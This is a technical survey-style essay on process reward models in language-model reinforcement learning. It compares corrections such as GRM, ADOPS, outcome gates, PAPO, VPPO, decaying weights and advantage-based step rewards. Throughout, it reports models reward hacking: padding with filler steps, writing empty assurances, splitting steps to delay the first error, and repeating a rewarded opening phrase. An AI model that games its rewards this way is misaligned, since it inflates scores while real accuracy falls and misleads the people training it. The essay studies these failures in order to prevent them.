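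In ordinary text, correct solutions tend to look careful, so a PRM can score well on a benchmark by relying partly on style. This reliance fails once training produces solutions that look careful but aren't. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found this with an evaluator that judged whole responses by answering questions about them. In long runs, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the responses filled with assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The collapse did not occur when the evaluator could see the true answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%.

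## Which corrections keep the final answer in charge?

Scores for step correctness don't depend on whether a response finishes its task. A developer who uses them therefore also needs an outcome reward and a way to stop the scores from outweighing it. One approach adjusts the scores so that their total can't favour a wrong answer. Other methods give process reward only for correct answers, use the process reward model only to locate the first mistake in a failed solution, or stop using the process reward before training ends.

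### Subtracting the mean score

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two methods from research on agents that earn bonuses for exploring. The simpler one is Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). If F̄ is the mean PRM score of a response's steps, step t earns

F′_t = F_t − F̄.

GRM's corrected scores add up to zero for every response, no matter how many filler steps it contains. GRM therefore passes the equal-totals test, and each response's return equals its outcome reward.

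Training keeps this guarantee if every step gets credit for the whole response's total, but then the PRM has no effect at all. With the return-to-go, the PRM does have an effect, and the guarantee fails. In a response of two steps, the first step's process credit is zero, because it covers the full total. The second step's process credit is

F₂ − (F₁ + F₂)/2 = (F₂ − F₁)/2.

F₁ is already fixed when the model chooses its second step, but F₂ is not. Suppose the first step scored 0.5, and the model can continue with a step that scores 0.5 and succeeds 60% of the time or with one that scores 0.9 and succeeds 50% of the time. Their credits, including the outcome reward, are 0.6 and 0.7, so the updates favour the step that succeeds less often.

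In a response of T steps, the process credit of step t is

(t − 1)(T − t + 1)/T × (mean score from step t on − mean score before step t).

The factor in front is zero for the opening, so only the outcome reward affects that choice. It is largest in the middle, reaching 5 in a twenty-step response. At that point, raising the mean score of the remaining steps by 0.2 earns as much credit as a correct answer.

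As with Delta, the cause is that a high score on a late step lowers the rewards of earlier steps, and the late step's return-to-go leaves those rewards out. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier version of GRM that required "future-agnostic" bonuses, roughly those that do not depend on what the agent does later. The version for language models drops one condition of this kind. A developer could avoid the problem by using the raw scores as rewards and subtracting their sum at the last step. The process credit of step t would then be minus the sum of the scores before it, which step t cannot change.

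### Keeping every wrong answer below every correct one

The other method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), lets totals differ. Forbes and Wang (2025) developed it for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are extremely rare. The version for language models waits until the response is finished and its correctness is known. Let U be the sum of PRM scores from a given step to the end, and U\* the highest such sum from the same prefix, or zero if that is negative. ADOPS adds this correction to the step's score:

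- min(0, 1 + U\* − U − ε) if the answer is wrong
- max(0, U\* − U) if the answer is correct

Here ε is a small positive margin. After the correction, a wrong response receives at most 1 + U\* − ε in process reward, while a correct one receives at least U\* plus the outcome reward of 1, so the correct response always has the higher total. This holds even if U\* is a poor estimate, as long as all the responses being compared use the same value.

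A model that can always write a correct response will therefore do so under ADOPS, but a model that sometimes fails may choose the wrong opening. In the example with two openings and no filler, U\* at the prompt is 0.9, so a correct response earns 1.9 after either opening. A wrong response keeps its PRM score, which is 0.5 after X and 0.9 after Y. The expected returns are 0.6 × 1.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.34 for X and 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.40 for Y, so ADOPS makes Y optimal. GRM keeps X optimal because its totals are equal.

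Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 responses to 5,750 exam questions, with a label of 1 or −1 for each line of reasoning. For each question, they checked which responses had the highest total reward. The table gives percentages of all responses.

| Type of response | Raw scores | Delta | GRM and ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with the highest total | 3.2 | 13.5 | 0 |
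| Correct, with a lower total | 44.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Correct, with the highest total | 7.4 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Wrong, with a lower total | 44.6 | 34.2 | 47.8 |

The 44.8% for raw scores overstates the problem. Each question has about fifteen responses, and when several are correct, the one with the most good lines usually scores highest among them. That shrinks the set of optimal responses but doesn't rank a wrong answer first. A more informative figure is the share of responses with the highest totals that were wrong, which was about 30% (3.2 out of 10.6).

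The two figures for Delta are hard to interpret together. If almost every correct response still has the highest total, many of the 13.5% must be wrong responses that tie with correct ones or come from questions without a correct response. Forbes and colleagues don't separate these cases.

The zeros for GRM and ADOPS follow from the formulas, so the test confirms the arithmetic. It could not expose the problem with return-to-go because it compares the totals of finished responses. The abstract reports no training run, and there is no evidence yet that either method helps a language model learn.

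### Paying only for correct answers

A gate, which gives process reward only if the final answer is correct, is easier to build. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends one after a run that added bonuses for certain behaviours to the correctness reward. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The paper argues that weighting these rewards differently would only have moved the problem elsewhere.

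Gates come in two forms. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for visual evidence, multiplies the outcome reward by the process reward. *ReCode* (2025), which trains a model to write programs, adds the process reward to the outcome reward if the program works. A correct answer with a process score of zero still earns the full outcome reward when the rewards are added, but when they are multiplied it earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer.

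Either gate removes the reward for a wrong answer with a good-looking solution. It also changes which risks are worth taking, because a high process score now counts in proportion to the chance that the final answer is correct. In the example, the additive gate gives 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90 for X and 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 for Y, so Y, the riskier opening, becomes optimal. X would be optimal if the weight on the process score were below two thirds.

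For an additive gate with weight w and scores between 0 and 1, the new optimum keeps at least 1/(1 + w) of the best attainable success rate. The 80% bound for the quality score discussed earlier is of the same kind, because that score was also a gate. A product has no such bound if scores can approach zero. For example, a route that succeeds 90% of the time with a score of 0.1 earns 0.09, which is less than the 0.1 earned by a route that succeeds 10% of the time with a score of 1.

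A gate that adds up the step scores doesn't stop padding either. In the example, Y with twenty filler steps would earn 0.5 × 5.9 = 2.95 under an additive gate, against 0.95 without filler. Using a single bounded score for the whole response avoids this.

### PAPO

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, tested a product gate and a more elaborate one on mathematics problems. Their process score comes from a language model that compares the solution with a reference and gives the whole of it 0, 0.5 or 1. (It is a score for reasoning, not a reward for each step.)

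Training Qwen2.5-7B on this score alone raised accuracy to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. Responses then grew much longer while accuracy stagnated. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, as the reward reached its maximum of 1. By then the model was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question. Having the reference solution evidently did not stop the judge from rewarding this filler.

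Training on the outcome reward alone was stable, but the share of responses with zero advantage, which provide no learning signal, rose from about 40% to 69%, largely because more groups were entirely correct. The product gate avoided the collapse but hardly improved accuracy. Tan and colleagues explain that when rewards in mixed groups are standardised only once, the large gap between right and wrong answers obscures differences in quality.

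PAPO therefore computes two advantages and adds them. It standardises the outcome reward over the whole group, as GRPO does, and the process score over the correct responses only. A response gets no process advantage if it is wrong or is the only correct one in its group. Suppose a group has two wrong responses and two correct ones with process scores of 1 and 0.5. The outcome advantage is −1 for each wrong response and +1 for each correct one. The process advantages of the correct responses are +1 and −1, so the better one gets a total of 2, the other correct one gets 0, and the wrong ones stay at −1.

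The table shows the highest accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems.

| Training signal | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 46.3 |
| Product of outcome and process rewards | 46.7 |
| Two advantages, both standardised over the whole group | 49.6 |
| PAPO | 51.3 |

So most of the gain comes from standardising the two rewards separately, and the restriction to correct responses adds 1.7 points. PAPO beat training on the outcome reward in 28 of 30 comparisons (five models on six benchmarks, averaged over three runs). Tan and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. Giving correct responses random scores worked worse than giving them no scores, and rewarding the length of correct responses raised accuracy to 47.0% before it fell to 40.5%.

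These results are better than most corrections can show, but PAPO has no proof that it preserves the optimum, and in the example it doesn't. Suppose half of a large group opens with X and half with Y, and each correct solution has its opening's score. The average advantage is about −0.45 for X and +0.45 for Y, whereas the outcome advantage alone would be +0.10 for X and −0.10 for Y. Standardising stretches any difference to the same size, so scores of 0.50 and 0.51 would give the same result, and a developer can't limit the distortion by choosing a scorer whose scores lie close together.

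A correct answer can receive a lower total advantage than a wrong one. Suppose a group of sixteen has ten correct responses, nine with a process score of 1 and one with 0.5. The response scoring 0.5 gets an outcome advantage of about 0.8 and a process advantage of −3, for a total of −2.2, while each wrong response gets −1.3. The update would therefore penalize a correct solution with a minor flaw more than an incorrect one. With the eight responses per group that Tan and colleagues used, correct answers always have a higher total than wrong ones, though sometimes only slightly.

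### Mixing the signals without a gate

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also combines the two signals as advantages, but it lets wrong responses earn process credit. It cuts a response at up to five points where the model is most unsure of the next token, and a PRM scores each segment. Each token's advantage is its segment's standardised score, (score − 0.5)/0.289, plus the response's outcome reward minus the group's mean. The outcome reward is +1 or −1, with a deduction for long responses.

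They designed this after they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on process rewards alone and its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. They argue that this happened because low scores on early segments make the model less likely to reach the later, better ones, but they describe their mathematical argument for this as incomplete.

The outcome reward has limited control in this mixture. If half the group is correct, a wrong response loses 1 on every token, but any segment in it that scores above 0.79 gains more than 1 from the PRM, so the update still reinforces that segment. In a group without a correct answer, the outcome part is zero and only the PRM counts. In the example, before the same group mean is subtracted from both, X gets 0.2, all from the outcome, and Y gets 1.38, all from its score, so the updates favour Y.

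Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 64.4% on 500 MATH problems with PRPO, compared with 61.2% with GRPO and 64.2% with the method of Cheng and colleagues, which credits a response with its worst step score. With only 500 problems, the 3.2-point gain over GRPO is weak evidence by itself, although the larger model also gained 2.2 points. The failures are more informative. Accuracy was 2.4% when Ding and colleagues cut the responses at random points and 29.8% when they cut at equal intervals, both well below the untrained model's 49.8%. Standardising the PRM scores by their own mean and spread, instead of by fixed values, worked at first, but accuracy dropped to nearly zero from the sixth epoch on. If the outcome reward is in control, poorly placed cuts should slow learning but not destroy what the model could already do.

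### Using the PRM only to find the first mistake

A gate doesn't help on problems the model never solves, because every response in the group gets zero reward. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) take their process signal from those failed responses. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct part averaged 34% of the steps.

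On 8 of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, the model failed 32 times in a row but found the answer when it continued from one of its own correct beginnings. Some of these successes may be due to the extra attempts, since 32 continuations from each of up to 32 beginnings add as many as 1,024.

Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO) relies less on the PRM than the methods above. It treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first mistake and doesn't use the scores for anything else. A correct response gets a reward of 1 at its end. A wrong response gets a reward of 0.5 at the end of its correct part, so the steps before the mistake get a credit of 0.5, and the mistake and all later steps get 0. The update subtracts the group's average from these credits.

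The totals are unequal, so the potential-based guarantee does not apply, but VPPO can still come close to a harmless reward. If every wrong response contained a correct beginning, the total reward would be 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a wrong one, which only rescales and shifts the outcome reward. In the example, X would earn 0.8 and Y 0.75. Liu and colleagues measured 88%, so the approximation is fairly good on average.

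VPPO can favor the wrong route if one route's failures start with correct steps more often than another's, or if the PRM misplaces the first mistake. The example's PRM scores X at 0.5, below the threshold, so VPPO would treat that opening as a mistake. X would then earn 0.6 and Y 0.75, making Y optimal even though it is the worse opening. A strict PRM will often give a low score to a loosely justified step like X, even if the step works.

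The first version of VPPO could also be exploited. The model labelled its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and learned to split a large step containing an error into many small ones, so that more of the text came before the first mistake. A wrong response still gets 0.5 in total however many correct steps it has, but the 0.5 now comes later, so the tokens between its old and new positions get a return-to-go of 0.5 instead of 0. The return-to-go again leaves out an earlier reward that the model's later choices have changed.

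Liu and colleagues reduced the exploit by giving no reward for the last part of the correct beginning, a stretch as long as the prompt. They chose that length because it worked best in practice, and they consider the problem only partly solved. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Mean PRM score plus outcome | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
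| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO performs best on all three models, and adding the mean PRM score gives worse results than leaving the PRM out. VPPO's gains are small, however, and about two thirds of its gain on Qwen3-8B-Base comes from a single contest, on which accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. With 128 attempts at each AIME problem, the three models still solved between 2.5 and 6.6 percentage points more problems after VPPO than after GRPO.

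### Withdrawing the step reward during training

A developer can also let the process reward distort the optimum for a while and then remove that reward. Behboudian and colleagues proposed one such method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), after finding the error in the proof about turning any advice into a potential. The agent learns one set of values from the real reward and another from the advice. It multiplies the advice values by a weight, adds them to the real-reward values, and chooses the action with the highest total. The weight starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches 0 after C episodes.

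The original PIES method never changes the reward, although Forbes and colleagues describe it as shrinking the coefficient of a shaping reward. Advice affects which actions the agent tries, but the agent learns its values only from the real reward. Once the weight on the advice reaches zero, the agent acts on those values alone. In the grid of four squares, it found the optimal policy even when advised to move away from the goal.

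The best speed for withdrawing the advice depends on how good the advice is. For that grid, Behboudian and colleagues used C = 50 with good advice and C = 5 with bad advice. Choosing C this way requires knowing whether the advice is good, and a developer who knew that would have little need for the protection.

A language model trained with GRPO has no separate table of values, so developers shrink the weight on the process reward itself. In the example, adding the raw scores favours Y when their weight is above 0.25, and filler adds to the return at any positive weight. The distortion can persist even after the weight reaches zero. If the model by then opens with X only once in a thousand responses, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain X, so the outcome reward is unlikely to restore it.

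The video-editing agents in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* probably avoided this because the weight on the process reward reached zero at update 30, after which the outcome reward began to fall in the fixed-weight run. They also kept some of what the process reward had taught them, reasoning at greater length and reflecting more often than agents trained with the fixed weight.

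*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5, a large commercial model, was trained with the same approach. Its training rewarded a coordinating model for completing the task and added two temporary rewards, one for real gains in speed from running sub-agents in parallel and one for having every sub-agent finish its work. The weights on both temporary rewards fell to zero during training so that the coordinator could not keep earning reward for launching unnecessary sub-agents. The developers have not published a comparison with fixed weights, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

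*From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) compares schedules for weighting process rewards in a model that answers questions using retrieved documents. A linear decline did worst, lowering the share of exactly correct answers by 2.35 points on average, apparently because the process rewards faded too soon. Fixed weights were fairly stable and did better, though not as well as the paper's own schedule. Withdrawing the process reward therefore does not in itself improve results if that reward was doing little harm.

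A temporary bonus does less damage while it lasts if only correct responses can receive it. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) adds a bonus only to correct responses that also resemble what the model writes when its prompt includes expert examples. The bonus starts at 1, equal to the reward for a correct answer, and declines linearly to zero. Wrong answers never receive any reward, and by the end all correct answers receive the same reward.

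Some tasks may need the bonus throughout training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent's performance fell as Forbes and Wang reduced the weight on its exploration bonuses.

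## Are estimates of progress safer than scores of correctness?

Gates, subtractions and schedules are all meant to limit the harm from a PRM that rewards steps for being correct. A developer could instead reward each step for how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer. In principle, this removes the conflict between process and outcome rewards, because both then measure the same thing. In practice, it depends on whether the updates also count how later steps change that chance, and published methods differ on this.

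### Value and change in value

Take any fixed policy μ, and let V(s) be the probability that μ reaches a correct answer when it continues from prefix s. A finished response has nothing left to continue, so its value is its outcome reward, 1 or 0. The next prefix follows with certainty from the step, so the advantage of a step under μ is the value after it minus the value before it:

A(s, a) = V(s′) − V(s).

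Over a whole response, these differences telescope to the outcome reward minus V(prompt). If a developer adds them to the outcome reward with weight α, the return is

(1 + α) × (outcome reward) − α × V(prompt).

This scales and shifts the return of every response to a prompt in the same way, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking is preserved even if μ is a poor policy, because the value of a finished response doesn't depend on μ. Under a KL penalty, rescaling moves the optimum, so the developer would also have to multiply β by 1 + α to preserve it.

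PRMs trained on sampled continuations usually output the value itself. Many developers use the value after a step, also called the step's Q-value, directly as the reward. Suppose α is 1 and μ opens with X and Y equally often, so V(prompt) = 0.55. The table compares the two rewards.

| | Change in value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for opening X | +0.05 | 0.6 |
| Reward for opening Y | −0.05 | 0.5 |
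| Reward for each filler step | 0 | 0.6 after X, 0.5 after Y |
| Expected return, X without filler | 0.65 | 1.2 |
| Expected return, Y without filler | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Expected return, X with twenty filler steps | 0.65 | 13.2 |
| Expected return, Y with twenty filler steps | 0.45 | 11.0 |

As before, the value column does not include a score for the answer. The estimates are perfect in both columns, but summing raw values rewards the same good opening again at every filler step. With one filler step, Y gets a total reward of 1.5, which is more than X gets with none.

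### Double payment without any filler

Values can mislead even when every response has the same length. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves this with a two-step task. The first step is a choice between routes B and C, and earns nothing. The second step earns 1 or 0 on route B, and 2/3 or 1/2 on route C. The best policy takes B and earns 1. The policy μ that supplies the estimates also takes B, but always makes the worse choice at the second step.

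| | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with the better second step | 1 | 2/3 |
| Q-values of the two steps | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Advantages of the two steps | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values takes route C and loses a third of the attainable reward. The Q-value of the first step already includes what μ would earn later on route C, and the Q-value of the second step counts that reward again. With advantages, the second step is credited only with its improvement over the value already counted at the first step.

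The companion theorem states that, for any policies π and μ, the expected total of μ's advantages along π's responses equals the expected reward of π minus that of μ. The expected reward of μ doesn't depend on π, so choosing π to maximise this total also maximises the true reward, even without a separate outcome reward. Jia and colleagues conclude that the common practice of using Q-values as rewards is "theoretically incorrect". Their counterexample proves that this practice can fail, but it doesn't show how often that happens on real problems.

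### A separate policy to measure progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, trained language models with advantages as step rewards. They call the policy μ the prover and argue that it should differ from π, the policy they train. If the two are the same, the advantages only repeat the signal from the outcome reward. A very weak prover fails from every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from every prefix, so in both cases the advantages are close to zero. A useful prover succeeds after some of π's steps and fails after others.

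One way to build such a prover is to let π try K times and count a success if any attempt is correct. This prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K, where Q is the probability that π succeeds in one attempt. On a hard problem where π succeeds 6% of the time after one step and 5% after another, four attempts widen the gap from 1 percentage point to about 3.4. On the easier example with openings X and Y, four attempts shrink the gap from 10 percentage points to 3.7.

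Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much one small update improves π. The bound has two terms: the variance of the prover's advantages over the steps that π might write, and the average product of the prover's advantages and π's own. A good prover's advantages should therefore differ clearly between steps without conflicting too much with π's.

However, the variance term can't be right. Suppose π almost never succeeds after either opening, while the prover succeeds half the time after X and never after Y. The prover's advantages then vary a lot, but an update towards X barely improves π, which still almost always fails after X. The proof reverses a sign when it turns an equation into the bound. Under the paper's update rule with α = 1, the gain from a small update is proportional to the average of (A^π)² + A^π A^μ, where A^π and A^μ are the advantages under π and the prover. So the prover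 adds to the immediate gain only where its advantages have the same sign as π's. An update towards X could still help later, once π has learned to continue from there. The case for a separate prover rests on experiments that test this.

In a toy experiment, Setlur and colleagues supplied almost exact advantages to a small network that had to write a sequence of ten tokens containing a hidden string of five. With a prover of medium strength, the network reached 100% success in 350 updates, while training on the outcome reward alone was ineffective. Provers that were much weaker or much stronger did not help.

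The mathematics experiments used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A verifier learned the prover's success rates from over 300,000 prefixes, with twenty sampled continuations for each. Compared with training on outcomes alone, adding the advantages raised test accuracy by more than 7% for both models, and the smaller model reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The trained models also solved some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The weaker of two provers, the original 2-billion-parameter model, worked better for both models. The policy being trained outperformed each prover within a few updates, but the gains continued.

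### Credit for one step at a time

Neither the telescoping argument nor the theorem of Jia and colleagues covers this training method. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a),

where Q^π is the chance that π succeeds after the step. The credit includes the step's own advantage under the prover and leaves out the advantages of all later steps. Their objective measures the advantages on prefixes written by the previous version of the policy, so the gradient takes those prefixes as given. Jia and colleagues present their theorem as a guarantee for this approach, but the theorem is about policies that maximise the sum.

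The difference matters when the prover and the trained policy have different strengths. Suppose a weak prover can do Y's routine calculation but usually fails with X's substitution, so it succeeds 40% of the time after Y, 20% after X and 30% from the prompt. The trained policy still succeeds 50% of the time after Y and 60% after X. The table uses α = 5, the weight that Setlur and colleagues chose for the smaller model.

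| | Opening X | Opening Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for the trained policy | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Opening's own advantage under the prover | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Average advantage of the later steps | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Credit with the opening's own advantage only | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Credit with all advantages | 2.1 | 1.5 |

If a step is credited only with its own advantage, Y gets more credit than X at any α above 0.5. If later advantages count too, X gets more credit at every positive α, because the trained policy's better continuations from X offset the low credit X gets from the prover. The same thing happens in the two-route task, where own-step credit favours route C once α exceeds 2/3 if the policy already makes the best second step.

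Adding up the later advantages would restore the guarantee, but the choice of prover would then change only the noise in the updates. The average process credit for a step would be α[Q^π(s, a) − V^μ(s)], and V^μ(s) would act as a baseline because it is the same for every step available at s. The gains from choosing a good prover therefore depend on giving up the guarantee, and the experiments suggest that this can be a good trade if the prover mostly agrees with the policy.

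Setlur and colleagues also tried the prover's Q-values in place of its advantages. In several runs, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never found better solutions. A trivial step like this has a positive Q-value, so an algorithm that sees only a few sampled steps may reinforce it before trying the alternatives. Its advantage is close to zero, which avoids the problem. The failure resembles the one in the counterexample of Jia and colleagues, but it doesn't come from counting reward twice. With own-step credit, a step's Q-value and its advantage differ by V^μ(s), so on average they favour the same steps.

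### Step rewards from labels on whole responses

Estimating values by sampling is expensive. With ten steps and eight continuations for each, one problem needs eighty extra responses. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step rewards from labels on finished responses alone. They train a language model π_φ so that the score

r(y) = κ log[π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

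is high for correct responses and low for wrong ones. Here π_ref is a fixed reference model and κ is a scale, which they set to 0.05. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so r(y) is a sum with one term per token. Those terms serve as the process rewards, which the paper calls implicit.

Let q(s) be the sum of the terms up to prefix s. It starts at zero, and each step's reward is the change in q, so the process rewards of a response add up to r(y). Yuan and colleagues prove that

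q(s) = κ log E[exp(r(y)/κ)],

where the average is over the reference model's continuations from s. They describe q as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but the formula is an identity that holds for any two language models, including an untrained π_φ. It averages the learned score r, which may be wrong. It also weights good continuations heavily. The result lies between the mean and the maximum of r, and comes closer to the maximum as κ shrinks.

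In the example, suppose training succeeds fully, so that r equals the outcome reward minus a constant. The identity fixes this constant at about 0.97 because q is zero at the prompt. With κ = 0.05, opening X then earns about +0.004 and opening Y about −0.005, compared with ±0.05 for ordinary advantages. A correct response earns +0.03 in total and a wrong one −0.97. These totals are the outcome reward minus 0.97, so they leave the optimum unchanged, but the rewards barely distinguish the openings.

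Yuan and colleagues trained models on the outcomes of eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. These models were better at picking correct answers from sets of finished solutions than a PRM the team trained on labels from sampled continuations. That method needed 38.8 times as much computation as training on outcomes. Adding step labels brought no further gain. These tests did not involve reinforcement learning.

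Jia and colleagues offer some theoretical support for learning step rewards in this way. They use least squares to fit step rewards whose sums match the observed outcomes, without any labels for individual steps. They prove that if the data covers the steps a policy might take, learning from outcomes requires more data than learning from true step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. That condition is very demanding for text because a prefix contains its whole history, so covering every possible final step means covering every response, as they point out for token-level training.

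### PRIME

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) brought this reward into reinforcement learning under the name PRIME. PRIME keeps training the reward model π_φ alongside the policy, using the policy's latest responses and a label for whether each answer is correct. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), each token's advantage combines the outcome reward with the process rewards from that token onward, using the other responses in the group as a baseline.

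Counting all later process rewards avoids the problem with own-step credit. From prefix s, they add up to r(y) − q(s), and q(s) is fixed before the model chooses its next step. Errors in q at later prefixes therefore don't change which step gets more credit on average. Errors in r(y) do change this, because a wrong response with a high score gets too much credit. Updating π_φ defends against such errors, since the wrong response enters the training data with its true label soon after the policy begins to write it. The rewards still telescope during these updates as long as one version of π_φ scores the whole response.

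*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* reports that reinforcement learning improved a supervised model, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, by an average of 15.1% on several reasoning benchmarks. The final model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth as much training data. Both comparisons include all the effects of reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much the process reward contributed.

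Two later papers try to widen the range of tasks. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME needs outcomes that are simply right or wrong. Its method learns from pairs of attempts in which one did better, and compares π_φ with the policy's previous version. The step rewards again add up to a learned score for the whole attempt, so the accuracy of that score matters most here too. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) objects that PRIME relies on strict assumptions about the reward and the policy. It learns a reward from expert solutions instead and reports better results on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. Cancellation along the response doesn't need those assumptions, because it follows from taking the logarithm of a product. A reward inferred from expert solutions is less closely tied to the outcome, since it can favour whatever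 else those solutions have in common.

### Step rewards from the KL penalty

Part of the training objective already varies from step to step. The KL penalty charges each token according to log(π/π_ref), and an early token affects how much the later ones will cost. GRPO implementations usually charge each token for its own deviation only. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, a paper first titled *PRL* for "process reward learning", derive the gradient of the full objective and find that token i should receive

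A_i − β Σ_(j≥i) log[π(a_j | s_j) / π_ref(a_j | s_j)],

where A_i is the usual GRPO advantage. The sum is the return-to-go of the penalty.

Suppose that after opening X, the policy writes a sentence that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the penalty for that sentence is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, which is more than X's lead of 0.1 over Y. Y is therefore the better opening under the full objective, but an update that gives each token only its own penalty still favours X. As with the prover's advantages, leaving out later terms changes which of the two openings is reinforced.

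These step rewards have different totals for different responses, so they would fail the equal-totals test if a developer added them as a bonus. They are harmless here because they are already part of the objective, but they provide no new information about which steps are good. Yao and colleagues add the sum after GRPO has standardised the outcome rewards, because adding it earlier would change the objective. In their main experiment with a large model, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model than with the usual penalty.

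### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

All these methods rely on estimates. If the developer computes advantages as differences between one model's estimates, those estimates act as a potential. Their errors then cancel in the return, as long as the last value is the real outcome.

If a PRM predicts each step's advantage separately, its errors don't cancel. If it overrates every filler step by 0.02, fifty of them add as much reward as a correct answer, so the policy again has an incentive to pad its solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, identifies this flaw in summing step scores, noting that the sum amplifies a PRM's errors and lets the policy exploit them.

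A developer can also estimate values from fresh samples during training. If the value of a prefix is estimated from one set of samples when the model reaches it and another when the model leaves it, the errors don't cancel within a response. With eight samples each time and success rates near one half, the total reward for a response of twenty steps has a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is larger than the reward for a correct answer. Reusing the first estimate for each prefix removes most of this noise. Even without reuse, the errors average out to zero and change with every sample, so the policy can't learn to exploit them, whereas a trained model's errors recur every time it sees the same text.

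Own-step credit loses this protection even when the advantages come from a single potential. If the verifier of Setlur and colleagues overrated one prefix by 0.2, the step leading to that prefix would gain 0.2 × 5 = 1 in credit, using their weight of 5 for the smaller model. The next step would lose the same amount, but that loss would not count against the step that caused it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that common training methods for PRMs make precise step labels critically important, although such labels are hard to get. The precision of these labels affects which policy training ends with under own-step credit, but only how fast the policy learns under a fixed potential with the true outcome at the end.

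Jia and colleagues also bound the damage that errors can do when the estimated advantages are summed. If their mean squared error on the training data is ε, and the policy comes within δ of maximising the estimated reward, its true reward is at most

2H√(Cε) + δ

below the best attainable. H is the number of steps, and C measures how much more often some policy could reach a step than the training data does. For text, C can be astronomically large. If each of twenty steps has ten options and the data covers all combinations evenly, C is 10²⁰, and the bound is informative only if ε is below about 10⁻²³. A low average error on ordinary solutions therefore guarantees little, because it is compatible with a large error on a rare kind of text, and reinforcement learning can make that text common.

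## What does a step reward gain if it cannot change the optimum?

The training speedup from potential-based shaping depends on how the algorithm uses rewards to assign credit, and it is modest when the algorithm uses full sampled returns.

### A potential acts as a baseline

Let γ be 1, let finished responses have potential zero, and let R be the outcome reward that a response eventually receives. With shaping, the return-to-go from prefix s_t is

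R + [Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)] + … + [0 − Φ(s_(T−1))] = R − Φ(s_t).

The subtracted number is already fixed when the model chooses its next step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out why subtracting such a number leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. For any function b of the prefix,

Σ_a π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) ∇Σ_a π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of the available steps always add up to 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a baseline is "not a reward-shaping term", since it doesn't change what the agent optimises. That is true of most shaping, but potential-based shaping with full returns is a baseline. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives this equivalence for a language model whose step rewards come from expert demonstrations, and points out that it supplies a baseline without a separate value network.

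A baseline changes how noisy the updates are. In the example with two openings, suppose the model opens with X and Y equally often, and a single parameter, the log-odds of X, controls the choice. Each response then contributes +0.5 × (R − c) to the update if it opened with X and −0.5 × (R − c) if it opened with Y, where c is the potential of the prompt. The last column gives the number of responses at which the standard error of the average update equals the update itself.

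| Potential of the prompt | Average update | Variance | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.025 | 0.137 | 219 |
| 0.55 (the average success rate) | 0.025 | 0.061 | 98 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.587 | 939 |

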